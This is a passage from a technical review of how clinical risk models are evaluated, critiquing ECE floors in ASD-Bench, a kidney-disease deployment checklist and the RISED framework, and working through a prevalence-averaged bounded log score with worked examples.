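Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right for 85% of children, and its predictions fill five bins of about 100 children each. The expected gap in each bin is 0.8 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 0.029, so the expected ECE is also about 0.029. With ten bins of 50 children, it is about 0.04. Real models are more confident about some children than others, which lowers both figures slightly. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore typically have an ECE between 0.025 and 0.04.

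Six of the nine models in the panels have an ECE for children of 0.034 or less, and the tuned random forest has 0.037. The test set gives no good reason to prefer any of these seven on calibration. The difference between 0.018 for the default random forest and 0.022 for tuned XGBoost is meaningless, even if both figures are correct.

For the 164 adolescents, the same formula gives a chance error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07, so a perfectly calibrated model would fail a floor of 0.05 about half the time or more. This is mainly because the sample is small, but the difficulty of the task also contributes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, that chance error shrinks as accuracy rises if the model is right at least half the time. Models were less accurate on adolescents than on children, so the adolescent ECEs contain more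 chance error.

More patients would help, but many would be needed. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, samples of fewer than 500 cases were enough to reliably detect miscalibration only above 10 percentage points, and detecting 2 points took more than 10,000 cases. On that basis, ASD-Bench's test set for children is large enough to detect AdaBoost's calibration error of 0.190, but too small to check reliably whether a model meets a limit of 0.05.

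### Floors fixed before the results

A better screen would apply the same kinds of rule in a fixed order, starting with minimum requirements that the clinic sets before it sees any results. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols in advance to prevent "performance hacking", in which researchers adjust the evaluation until the results look good. ASD-Bench's limits were chosen to fit the models they were then used to judge, so they could have this effect even if no one intended it.

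Floors on calibration and robustness are not enough by themselves. A model that gives every child the same 60% risk has an ECE of zero and an R of 1, so it passes both floors, and no model can dominate it. Its F1 of 0.75 also looks respectable. *JUCAL* (2026), a study of uncertainty in classifiers, describes a subtler trick that makes ECE zero without changing a model's accuracy but discards all information about which individual predictions are uncertain. If AdaBoost gave every prediction for children the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall from 0.190 to zero with no change in F1 or R, and it would pass the screen.

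A minimum AUC would exclude the constant model, which scores 0.5. It would be better to require a higher net benefit than both referring everyone and referring no one, because this needs no arbitrary minimum. Van Calster and colleagues object to requiring a minimum sensitivity, such as finding 90% of cases, because the decision threshold needed to reach it depends on the population and may be unrelated to the harms of the errors. Net benefit avoids this problem. The net benefit requirement might also reject every ASD-Bench model for children, since none had a lower misclassification cost than referring every child at the threshold the benchmark used.

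Choosing a model should also require evidence that it meets a minimum standard, because a good result on one test set may be luck. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) sets out a method for choosing among settings of a trained model, and it works equally well for choosing among models. The analyst sets the highest tolerable average loss, α, and tests the hypothesis that a candidate's true average loss is above α. The analyst keeps the candidate only if the test rejects that hypothesis. To limit the chance of keeping any candidate whose true average loss is above α, the analyst uses stricter tests when there are more candidates.

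For example, suppose a clinic will tolerate errors for at most 15% of children, or about 75 of the 503 in the test set. If it tests a single model, it can conclude at the usual 5% level that the true error rate is below 15% only if the model makes no more than 61 errors. If it tests 17 models and divides the 5% equally among them (the Bonferroni correction), the limit falls to 53. Tuned XGBoost, one of the benchmark's most accurate models, would be on the borderline, with about 53 errors, assuming its missed cases and false alarms were equally common.

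### Dominance with confidence intervals

Among the models that pass the floors, the clinic can discard any that another model clearly dominates. At this step the clinic needs evidence that the other model dominates, because later steps cannot bring back a good model discarded over a chance difference.

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) shows how to measure the uncertainty of a Pareto front. It compares methods for shortening the reasoning that language models write before they answer. The analysis resamples the test cases with replacement 10,000 times, each time evaluating every method on the same sample and recomputing the front. On a test of responses to harmful requests, two methods from the original front stayed on it in 91.2% and 99.8% of the samples, but other methods sometimes joined them. A clinic could do the same with its patients and discard a model only if one particular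 model dominates it in, say, 95% of the samples.

Using the same patients for every model matters because models tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) therefore recommends confidence intervals for the difference between two models, and warns that this difference can be significant even when the models' separate intervals overlap.

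Suppose tuned XGBoost and the default random forest disagree about 30 of the 503 children, and XGBoost is right about 16 of them and the forest about 14. XGBoost then makes two fewer errors, which is about the difference their F1 scores imply. The standard error of that difference is roughly √30, or 5.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 more errors for XGBoost to 13 fewer, and the F1 scores are too close to show which model is better.

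Resampling the test set doesn't capture the uncertainty from training, because the trained models stay the same. Another random split of ASD-Bench's data might produce different models as well as different test patients. A clinic that wants to know whether one type of model is better than another therefore also needs to repeat the training, but a clinic choosing between two finished models doesn't.

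Calibration needs particular care here because, as Van Calster and colleagues note, comparing it between models often takes more data than measuring it for one model. The Brier score is a safer basis for ranking. For children, tuned XGBoost has a slightly better Brier score (0.074) than the default random forest (0.076), the reverse of their order on ECE. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) offers a significance test that compares classifiers on accuracy, AUC and the Brier score together.

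### A stated preference

Several models will usually remain, and the clinic then has to choose among them according to what it values. *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026), a study of bridge inspections, reports every method on the Pareto front for accuracy and computing time, checks calibration separately, and leaves the final trade-off to the engineer. ASD-Bench builds the trade-off into its screen, so a clinic that disagrees with it has to recompute the fronts.

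The clinic should base its preference on how it will use the model, since *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026), a comparison of clinical survival models, concludes that the intended use should determine the choice of measure. The paper also found that the measure used to tune the models could change their ranking, which is a reason to state the preference before tuning. A clinic that only needs to decide whom to refer might choose the model with the highest net benefit at the clinic's threshold after a realistic number of answers have been flipped. If doctors will tell parents the predicted risk, calibration should count for more, and the clinic will need a larger test set to measure it.

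When the remaining models perform almost equally well, it is sensible to choose the simplest. In the survival benchmark, regression models often performed about as well as machine learning and needed far less computing power. In ASD-Bench, the adults' labels appear to follow the questionnaire's scoring rule, so adding up the ten answers by hand could match the best of the 17 models.

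## Two pass-or-fail checklists: kidney disease and RISED

ASD-Bench took some of its limits from its own results, but two other frameworks from May 2026, a kidney-disease checklist and RISED, set theirs in advance. The kidney checklist adds up points for eight criteria, while RISED requires a model to pass every test that counts towards deployment. None of the models tested passed either, but several of the failures appear to come from how the data were prepared or how the limits were defined.

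### Five kidney-disease models in two hospitals

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease: logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost, a support vector machine and naive Bayes. The data came from *Chronic Kidney Disease* (Rubini, Soundarapandian and Eswaran, 2015), a public dataset with 24 measurements for each of 400 patients at a hospital in southern India, 250 of whom had the disease. Eniolade used 279 patients for training, 60 for recalibration and 61 for testing.

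All five models had an AUC of 1.00 on the 61 test patients. Each model came in three versions: uncorrected, recalibrated with Platt scaling, and recalibrated with isotonic regression, which converts the model's scores to probabilities using a step function that never decreases. Eniolade kept the version of each model with the lowest ECE, which ranged from 0.000 to 0.022 across the five models. These figures are optimistic because Eniolade used the same 61 patients to choose each version and to evaluate it.

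The second test used 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom (23.7%) counted as having kidney disease. AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and ECE rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. The records came from a 100-patient sample of the MIMIC-IV database that was released for software development and workshops, so Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test rather than a validation.

### Why the models called almost everyone diseased

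If a model gave all 97 patients a risk of 100%, its ECE would be 74/97, or 0.763, because 74 of them were healthy. Logistic regression had an ECE close to that, at 0.761. If a model gave one healthy patient a risk of 0% and everyone else 100%, its ECE would be 73/97, or 0.753, and its AUC would be 0.507. These are exactly the figures published for the random forest.

The AUC is close to 0.5 in this account because of tied scores. A sick and a healthy patient with the same score count as a half-correct pair, and isotonic regression can create such ties. If a model separates the recalibration patients perfectly, the staircase has a single step from 0 to 1, and every score above the step becomes 100%. The original scores may still have ranked the Boston patients usefully, but it is impossible to tell from the published AUCs. Naive Bayes, which Eniolade used without recalibration, also had an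 AUC of 0.477. It often produces probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1 by itself.

Eniolade names the lower prevalence in Boston as the most direct cause of the high ECE. But a change in prevalence alone (label shift) would not have stopped the models from separating the sick from the healthy. A model that gave every sick patient a risk of 100% and every healthy patient a risk of 0% would have kept an AUC of 1.00 and an ECE of zero.

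Eniolade also offers missing inputs as an explanation. Seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite, ankle swelling and several urine tests, were unavailable in Boston, so Eniolade filled in each with its median or most common value from the training data. This removed information, but in logistic regression, giving everyone the same value for an input shifts all the scores equally without changing their order.

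The models still had creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Eniolade labelled Boston patients by putting their creatinine, age and sex into a standard formula for kidney function, so ranking patients by creatinine alone should have nearly reproduced the labels. The models did no better than chance, which suggests that something else was wrong with their inputs.

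The most likely cause is a mismatch in how albumin was measured. Brett's annotated list of the variables, *Chronic kidney disease dataset*, describes albumin in the training data as a grade from 0 to 5 measured in urine. Healthy kidneys keep this protein in the blood, so a high grade is a sign of disease. For Boston, Eniolade took albumin from the hospital's laboratory table, in a list of mostly blood measurements such as creatinine and haemoglobin, so it was almost certainly blood albumin. The normal level in blood is about 3.5 to 5 grams per decilitre. A healthy patient with a blood albumin of 4 would therefore have had the same input value as someone with severe protein loss. Sicker patients often have less albumin in their blood, so their values would have been closer to those of healthy patients in the training data.

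Two other inputs were probably mismatched. Brett presumes that the blood pressures in the training data are diastolic, the lower of the two readings, but Eniolade used systolic pressures, which are typically about 40 points higher. Eniolade also used blood urea nitrogen in place of blood urea. Urea weighs about 2.14 times as much as the nitrogen it contains, so this error would have made patients look healthier. Rerunning the models with corrected inputs would show how much each mismatch mattered.

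The study does illustrate the danger that a hospital will connect the wrong variable to a model, a mistake that excellent results on the developer's own patients cannot reveal. Comparing the range of each input in the two hospitals would probably have exposed the albumin problem before anyone ran the models. But the study cannot show how much worse the models would have performed on genuinely different patients, or which would have performed best. Eniolade suggests that XGBoost did slightly better because it had learned more transferable patterns, but the results don't support that conclusion if the inputs were wrong.

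### Conformal prediction and its loss of coverage

Eniolade also tested conformal prediction, a method that gives each patient a set of plausible labels instead of a probability. The set may contain "disease", "no disease", both or neither. The aim was 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the correct label for at least 90% of patients. The standard method works as follows:

1. For each of the 60 recalibration patients, take 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.
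2. Sort the 60 results from smallest to largest and call the 55th q. (The 55th is 90% of 60 with a small correction for sample size.)
3. For a new patient, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.6, a label needs a probability of at least 0.4. A patient with a 55% risk then receives both labels, because the labels' probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. If q is 0.1, a label needs a probability of at least 0.9, and the same patient receives neither.

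The method guarantees 90% coverage on average, however poor the model's probabilities, as long as the new patients come from the same population as the recalibration patients. On the 61 Indian test patients, coverage was above 90% for four models but only 80.3% for logistic regression. Eniolade attributes this shortfall to logistic regression's poor calibration, but the guarantee does not depend on calibration. With so few patients, coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

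Coverage in Boston fell to between 21% and 25%. The number of patients given no label differed widely between models:

| Model | Coverage, India | Coverage, Boston | Boston patients given one label | Of these, correct | Boston patients given no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.803 | 0.237 | 97 | 23 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.967 | 0.206 | 78 | 20 | 19 |
| XGBoost | 0.967 | 0.227 | 46 | 22 | 51 |
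| Support vector machine | 0.918 | 0.216 | 91 | 21 | 6 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.247 | 96 | 24 | 1 |

A hospital can calculate coverage only once it knows which patients have the disease, so a fall in coverage is not an immediate signal that a model is outside its valid domain, although Eniolade describes it as one. The hospital can immediately calculate the share of patients to whom the model assigns no label. For XGBoost, that share rose from 2 of 61 patients in India to 51 of 97 in Boston, which would have been a clear warning. There would have been no such warning with logistic regression, because it assigned every Boston patient exactly one label.

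### Four points out of sixteen

The checklist awards 2 points for meeting a limit, 1 for coming within 20% of it and 0 otherwise.

| Criterion | Limit | Models that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AUC of at least 0.85 in Boston | 0 |
| Calibration | ECE of at most 0.10 in Boston | 0 |
| Calibration stability | ECE changes by at most 0.05 between hospitals | 0 |
| Coverage | at least 90% in Boston | 0 |
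| Coverage stability | coverage changes by at most 5 percentage points | 0 |
| Interpretability | at least 70% of Boston patients receive exactly one label | 4 |
| Subgroup calibration | ECE differs by less than 0.05 between subgroups | 0 |
| Transparency | code and pipeline are public | 5 |

XGBoost scored 2 out of 16 and the other four models scored 4. Every model received 2 points automatically because Eniolade had published the code. Publishing code is good practice, but it is a feature of the study as a whole, so those points cannot help a hospital choose between the models.

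The other 2 points went to models that gave most patients a single label, even though that label was usually wrong. According to the text, the four models met this criterion only in India, but their single-label rates in Boston, from 80% to 100%, also meet it. Eniolade concedes that the rate is not a useful measure without coverage. Here it reversed the ranking. XGBoost had the highest AUC and the lowest ECE in Boston, but came last because it gave no label to more than half of the unfamiliar patients. Those empty sets could have served as abstentions.

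The checklist also uses single estimates without allowing for chance. This made no difference to the verdict on calibration, because the lowest 95% confidence limit for any model's ECE in Boston was 0.594, but it would matter for better models. The subgroup criterion compared 55 patients under 65 with 42 older ones. In groups that small, a perfectly calibrated model could easily have ECEs that differ by 0.05. Eniolade suggests adding a measure of uncertainty to each criterion, as RISED does for some of its tests.

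### RISED's flip rates and verdicts

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, propose five dimensions for judging a model before deployment: reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability. Four of them count towards the decision, each with two tests:

| Dimension | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | altered inputs flip fewer than 5% of decisions on average | the patients' order barely changes (rank correlation above 0.95) |
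| Inclusivity | AUC differs by at most 0.05 between the best and worst subgroups | ECE is at most 0.10 in every subgroup |
| Sensitivity | moving the decision threshold flips at most 10% of decisions | at most 15% of patients are within 0.05 of the threshold |
| Deployability | the model scores all test patients within half a second | for at least 80% of patients, the most influential input is among the top three overall |

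The fifth dimension, equity, compares the model's scores with a separate measure of how much care patients need. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the chosen measure. In one dataset, the correlation was 0.149 with one measure and 0.762 with another. They therefore report equity but don't make it a condition for passing.

A flip is a change in a patient's yes-or-no classification. For altered inputs, the flip rate is

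patients whose classification changes when their inputs change / all patients

averaged over several kinds of alteration. For the threshold, it is

patients whose classification changes when the threshold moves from 0.5 to t / all patients

The framework tries 17 values of t from 0.10 to 0.90 and uses the largest flip rate.

RISED calculates a 95% confidence interval for the first test in each of reliability, inclusivity and sensitivity by resampling the test patients 1,000 times. A model passes a test if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive and the hospital needs to test the model on more patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 0.01 between a result and its limit takes about 1,500 patients for the altered-inputs test, 3,500 for the threshold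 test and at least 3,000 per subgroup for the AUC test.

They applied RISED to XGBoost models on seven sets of records, one of them synthetic:

| Data and outcome | Test patients | AUC | Flips from altered inputs | AUC gap between subgroups | Largest threshold flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients, adverse event | 2,000 | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
| Heart Disease (1989), heart disease | 61 | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
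| Diabetes 130 (1999–2008), readmission | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| NHIS survey (2024), heart disease | 1,950 | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| NHIS survey (2023), diabetes | 5,423 | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| NHANES survey (2021–2023), diabetes | 820 | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
| BRFSS survey (2024), heart disease | 8,978 | 0.767 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |

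All seven models passed the speed test, and the six models built on real data also passed all the second tests. No model passed all the first tests. NHANES was the only dataset without an outright failure, but its inputs included HbA1c, a blood test doctors use to diagnose diabetes.

In the synthetic data, the AUC gap was 0.059, above the limit of 0.05, but its interval ran from 0.042 to 0.066, so the verdict was inconclusive instead of a failure. RISED does not apply the same caution to every test. The ECE for Asian patients was 0.097, just inside the limit of 0.10, and counts as a pass. That result should also be inconclusive, because the test set included only about 114 Asian patients.

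Resampling can also give false certainty. Eniolade's random forest had an ECE of 0.000 on the 61 Indian patients, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.000. The model made no errors on those patients, so no resample could contain one. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses it to test whether a system's success rate is above a preset target. With 61 successes in 61 cases, the lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval is 61/(61 + 1.645²), or 95.8%, so an error rate of 4% is still plausible.

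### Altered inputs and subgroup gaps

Whether a model passes the test on altered inputs depends on which alterations the analyst chooses. For the synthetic patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues added two levels of random noise and raised everyone's age by 5% or 6%. Flip rates ranged from 2.5% to 10.1% and averaged 6.4%. Adding three more alterations with flip rates of 2.5% would have lowered the average to 4.7%, below the limit. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this and advise hospitals to test changes they expect, such as new units or diagnosis codes.

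A low flip rate may also mean only that few patients have predicted risks near the threshold. In the Diabetes 130 data, altered inputs flipped 0.04% of decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe this as passing "by three orders of magnitude", but the limit is 125 times the result, or about two orders of magnitude. The Brier score of 0.096 suggests that roughly 11% of patients were readmitted, and with an AUC of only 0.636, the model probably gave very few patients a risk near the 50% threshold. Altering the inputs could therefore change many predicted risks without moving anyone across it. A hospital would more likely act at a risk of 10% or 20%, where the flip rate could be much higher.

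The subgroup test compares the highest and lowest AUC, which exaggerates differences when there are many small groups. Suppose ten subgroups have the same true AUC, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates would average about 0.09, nearly twice the limit. Resampling does not remove this bias, because the resamples are drawn from data that already contain the exaggerated differences.

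RISED's rules exclude subgroups with fewer than 30 patients, but the reported gap of 0.328 for the 2024 NHIS survey includes groups of about 14 and 26. Without them, the gap is 0.221, which still fails. In the synthetic data, the reported gap is between patients aged 75 and over and patients whose race is recorded as "Other", although the rule is to compare groups within each characteristic separately. The gap by race alone was 0.031, which is within the limit.

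### What the limit on threshold flips measures

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.10 flips everyone with a predicted risk between 10% and 50%, and raising it to 0.90 flips everyone between 50% and 90%. Smaller moves flip fewer people, so the largest flip rate is the share of patients in the larger of those two groups. To pass, a model must therefore give at least 80% of patients a risk below 10% or above 90%.

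Few well-calibrated models of future illness can do that. In an invented example, two models predict risk for 1,000 patients. The first gives each patient the correct risk for their group, and the second understates the risk of the middle group.

| Patients | Actual risk | Calibrated model | Distorted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 420 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 80 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

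The distortion keeps the groups in the same order, so both models have an AUC of 0.79. RISED nevertheless prefers the distorted one:

| | Calibrated model | Distorted model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.088 |
| Largest threshold flip | 42%, fail | 8%, pass |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.103 | 0.050 |

The distorted model also passes the ECE limit of 0.10, provided its errors are similar in every subgroup. But at a 20% threshold, which British doctors used for heart risk, it misses all 126 cases in the middle group and has half the net benefit of the calibrated model.

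The flip rate also depends on how common the disease is. In the two NHIS surveys, the models had nearly the same AUC (0.836 and 0.839), but the largest flip rate was 22.5% for heart disease, which 7.5% of people had, and 32.5% for diabetes, which 11.2% had. A more common disease puts more people above a 10% risk, even if the model ranks them equally well.

The highest flip rate, 64.2%, came from the 2024 BRFSS telephone survey. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of questions about blood pressure and cholesterol, which probably made the model less accurate. But 21.1% of the people in this dataset had heart disease, nearly three times the rate in the NHIS data, so a much larger share should have a risk above 10% regardless of which questions were included. Testing the explanation would require comparing models with and without the two inputs on the same people.

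Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend adding more informative inputs, rather than recalibrating, when predicted risks are crowded around the threshold. That is sensible when such inputs exist, but otherwise the limit penalises a model whose predictions reflect real uncertainty. It also favours models that are falsely certain. If the reconstruction of Eniolade's random forest is right, every Boston patient had a predicted risk of 0% or 100%. Moving the threshold would not have changed any patient's classification, so the model would have passed with a perfect score despite being wrong about three-quarters of the patients.

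A decision curve over thresholds doctors might reasonably use would be a better test. A large number of flips is not harmful in itself, because lowering a threshold is supposed to change which patients receive treatment.

### Adding points or requiring every criterion

The kidney checklist is a compensatory rule, so a model can score well despite a fatal weakness. For example, a model could give every patient a risk of 62.5% in two hospitals where 62.5% of patients have kidney disease. Like the earlier constant forecasts, it would have an AUC of 0.5 but an ECE of zero in both hospitals. Conformal prediction would give every patient both labels, so coverage would be 100%. The model would fail on discrimination and on giving single labels, but it would pass five other criteria and get the 2 points for public code. Its total would be 12 out of 16, assuming that the disease is equally common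 in every subgroup. Eniolade does not say what total is high enough for deployment.

Points for near misses weaken the limits further. An AUC of 0.68 earns 1 point because it is within 20% of the 0.85 limit, and coverage of 72% also earns 1 point. Some criteria also overlap. Three of the eight concern calibration and three concern conformal prediction, while only one concerns discrimination, worth 2 of the 16 points.

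RISED avoids this trading by requiring a pass on every test that counts, but none of those tests sets a minimum AUC. Suppose 7.5% of people in every subgroup have heart disease, and a model gives everyone a risk between 7% and 8%, depending only on the day of the month they were born. The model is useless, but it is well calibrated, and no one's classification would flip at any threshold from 0.10 to 0.90. Its AUC is about 0.5 in every subgroup, so with enough patients to measure the gap precisely, it would also pass the inclusivity test. Since a single input explains all its predictions, it could pass all eight tests. Like ASD-Bench's screen, RISED needs a minimum net benefit, and the kidney checklist needs to make its discrimination limit compulsory.

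Requiring a model to pass every test also makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, its chance of passing all eight is only 43%. Each extra test should therefore protect patients from a distinct harm. However, this strict rule needs no correction for multiple tests to guard against approving a bad model. If each test wrongly passes an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time, the chance that such a model passes all eight is also at most 5%. RISED's correction for multiple tests guards against wrongly failing a model, which is usually the less dangerous error.

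Finally, a strict rule is of little help in choosing a model when they all fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three types of model on the synthetic patients:

| Model | AUC | Flips from altered inputs | AUC gap between subgroups | Largest threshold flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.963 | 2.7% | 0.056 | 18.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.961 | 6.4% | 0.059 | 19.9% |
| Random forest | 0.955 | 1.9% | 0.068 | 30.6% |

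RISED rejects all three models because none meets its limit on threshold flips. But logistic regression dominates XGBoost because it is better on all four measures. Most of the differences are small, but altered inputs flip less than half as many of logistic regression's decisions as of XGBoost's. They flip even fewer of the random forest's decisions, so it stays on the Pareto front with logistic regression. A hospital could drop XGBoost and compare the other two by net benefit at its own threshold.

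## One score for calibration, prevalence and error costs: an intensive-care example

ASD-Bench and the two checklists measure each property separately, so users need a rule for combining the results. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores et al.) instead proposes a single score, which averages the net benefit of a model's decisions over the disease rates a hospital expects.

They object to separate measures because AUC and ECE have different units. If one model is better by 0.02 on AUC and another by 0.02 on ECE, a hospital cannot tell which difference matters more to patients. In a companion paper, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) conclude that reporting both numbers leaves doctors with no principled way to decide.

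Flores and colleagues show that a calibrated model's AUC is its average accuracy over a range of prevalences. This expresses AUC in terms of decisions, but awkwardly, because the model's own scores, rather than the hospital, determine which prevalences count and by how much. Two models' accuracies are therefore averaged over different prevalences, even when the models are tested on the same patients.

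### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The new score builds on the Schervish representation, a result published in 1989 showing that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the cost of wrong decisions at different thresholds.

Patient 9 in the chest-pain example, who had a blocked artery and a predicted risk of 0.80, illustrates this for the Brier score. Suppose a false alarm costs t and a missed case costs 1 − t, which makes t the right threshold for scanning. Doctors whose threshold is below 0.80 correctly scan this patient. Those with a higher threshold miss the blockage, at a cost of 1 − t. Adding up that cost over all thresholds from 0.80 to 1 gives 0.2²/2, or 0.02, which is half of the patient's squared error of 0.04. The same is true of every patient, so the Brier score is twice the average cost of errors when all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally. The log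 score, another proper rule, weights thresholds evenly by their log odds, so extreme thresholds count for more than in the Brier score.

This equal weighting prompted an older objection. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, considered cancer surgery in which 20% of patients have cancer in nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does little harm, but leaving cancer behind leads to a recurrence, so it is reasonable to remove them when the risk of cancer is about 5% or higher. One test finds 95% of the cases and correctly clears 50% of patients without it. A second test finds 50% and clears 95%. The first is clearly preferable, but the second has the better Brier score. Removing nodes from no one also scores far better than removing them from everyone.

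| Test, policy or model | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Brier score limited to thresholds of 5–20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.12 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.18 |
| Remove nodes from everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.20 |
| Remove nodes from no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.14 | 0.160 | 0.15 |
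| Model that overestimates risk | 0.17 | 0.158 | 0.18 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.15 | 0.148 | 0.20 |

Half of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds above 50%, which no surgeon in this situation would use because that would mean counting an unnecessary operation as worse than a missed cancer.

The companion paper accepts the criticism and limits the average to plausible thresholds, as in the last column. The limited score ranks the sensitive test first and overestimating risk above underestimating it. Its ranking differs from that of net benefit at 5% mainly on removing nodes from everyone, because the average includes a threshold of 20%, where that policy has no net benefit.

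The last three figures in that column are recalculated from Assel's definitions because the companion paper's simulation appears to contain an error. In that simulation, a model that underestimates risk scores slightly better than the well-calibrated one (0.16 against 0.17). With a proper score, this could happen only by chance, which is implausible with a million simulated patients.

Limiting the thresholds can change which model ranks best on real data too. Guidelines recommend tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a woman's risk exceeds a threshold, which is 1.66%, 2% or 3% depending on the guideline. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they trained to perform well around 2%. That model had the worst Brier score (0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others) but the lowest cost of errors at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, about 18% below the rest.

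*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) answers the same objection by giving some thresholds more weight than others. This is more flexible than a range with hard limits, which ignores a threshold of 21% if the upper limit is 20%. But someone has to specify how quickly the weights decrease on either side of the most likely threshold, and Flores and colleagues argue that doctors would find it easier to name the lowest and highest plausible values.

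### From thresholds to prevalence

A change in prevalence has much the same effect as a change in threshold, because correcting for it moves the point in the ranking where treatment starts. Flores and colleagues use this to average over prevalences instead of thresholds:

1. Fix the costs of the two kinds of error, which determines the threshold t.
2. Choose the lowest and highest prevalence expected in use, a and b, from expert opinion, surveys or earlier estimates.
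3. For each prevalence in between, correct the predictions with Bayes' rule and see which patients reach the threshold.
4. Calculate the net benefit at each prevalence, and average the results evenly on the log-odds scale.

The log-odds scale suits prevalences that differ by factors of ten. The midpoint between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 1,000 on this scale, whereas their ordinary average is about 1 in 200.

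The calculation is easier than the steps suggest, because each patient has a single prevalence at which the decision changes. Call it π\*. If s is the patient's predicted risk and π₀ is the prevalence in the test data, then

π\*/(1 − π\*) = [t/(1 − t)] × [π₀/(1 − π₀)] ÷ [s/(1 − s)]

Doctors treat the patient if the prevalence is at least π\*. If π\* is below a or above b, it is replaced by the nearer limit, a step called clipping. Each patient then contributes:

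- with the outcome: ln[(1 − π\*)/(1 − b)] / L
- without the outcome: −[t/(1 − t)] × ln(b/π\*) / L

Here ln is the natural logarithm and L is the width of the range in log odds, ln[b/(1 − b)] − ln[a/(1 − a)]. The bounded log score is the average contribution of patients with the outcome plus the average contribution of those without it. The logarithms come from adding up true and false positives over all prevalences between π\* and b, allowing for how common patients with and without the outcome are at each prevalence.

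Flores and colleagues write the formula with a reward for true negatives instead of a penalty for false positives, which adds the same amount to every model's score. Their printed formula also has a constant that is twice as large as it should be, so with equal error costs it would give a perfect model an average accuracy of 200%.

### The score for the chest-pain model

In the chest-pain example, 40% of the patients had a blocked artery. Suppose the hospital wants a model that will also work in clinics where as few as 10% have one, so a is 0.10 and b is 0.40. The threshold t is still 0.20.

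| Patients | Blocked artery | Predicted risk | π\* | Decision for prevalences of 10–40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | no | 0.05 to 0.20 | 40% or more | no scan |
| 5 | yes | 0.30 | 28% | scan from 28% upwards |
| 6 | no | 0.40 | 20% | scan from 20% upwards |
| 8 | no | 0.70 | 7% | always scan |
| 7, 9, 10 | yes | 0.60 to 0.90 | 10% or less | always scan |

L is ln 6, or 1.79. Among the four ill patients, patients 7, 9 and 10 each contribute ln(0.9/0.6)/1.79 = 0.226 and patient 5 contributes ln(0.72/0.6)/1.79 = 0.102, for an average of 0.195. Among the six healthy patients, the penalty is 0.25 × ln(0.4/0.1)/1.79 = 0.193 for patient 8, 0.097 for patient 6 and zero for the other four, for an average of 0.048. The score is 0.195 − 0.048 = 0.147.

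| Model or policy | Bounded log score |
|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0.226 |
| Original model | 0.147 |
| Original model with every risk halved | 0.099 |
| Scan everyone | 0.033 |
| Scan no one | 0 |

Halving the risks leaves the AUC unchanged but lowers the score by 0.048. That is equivalent to finding about five fewer blocked arteries per 100 patients with no change in the number of unneeded scans. The original model scores 0.079 below a perfect one, mostly because it ranks some healthy patients above ill ones. Because both losses are in the same units, the hospital can see that imperfect ranking lowers the score more than halving the risks does, a comparison it could not make using AUC and ECE.

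### Errors that do not change decisions

In this example, the decision to scan depends on prevalence only for patients with a predicted risk between 0.20 and 0.60. Patients below this range would not be scanned even at a prevalence of 40%, and patients above it would be scanned even at 10%. If another model gave patients 1 to 4 a risk of 0.02 and patients 7 to 10 a risk of 0.98, its ECE with two bins would be 0.11 instead of 0.02, but its bounded log score would still be 0.147 because every decision would be the same.

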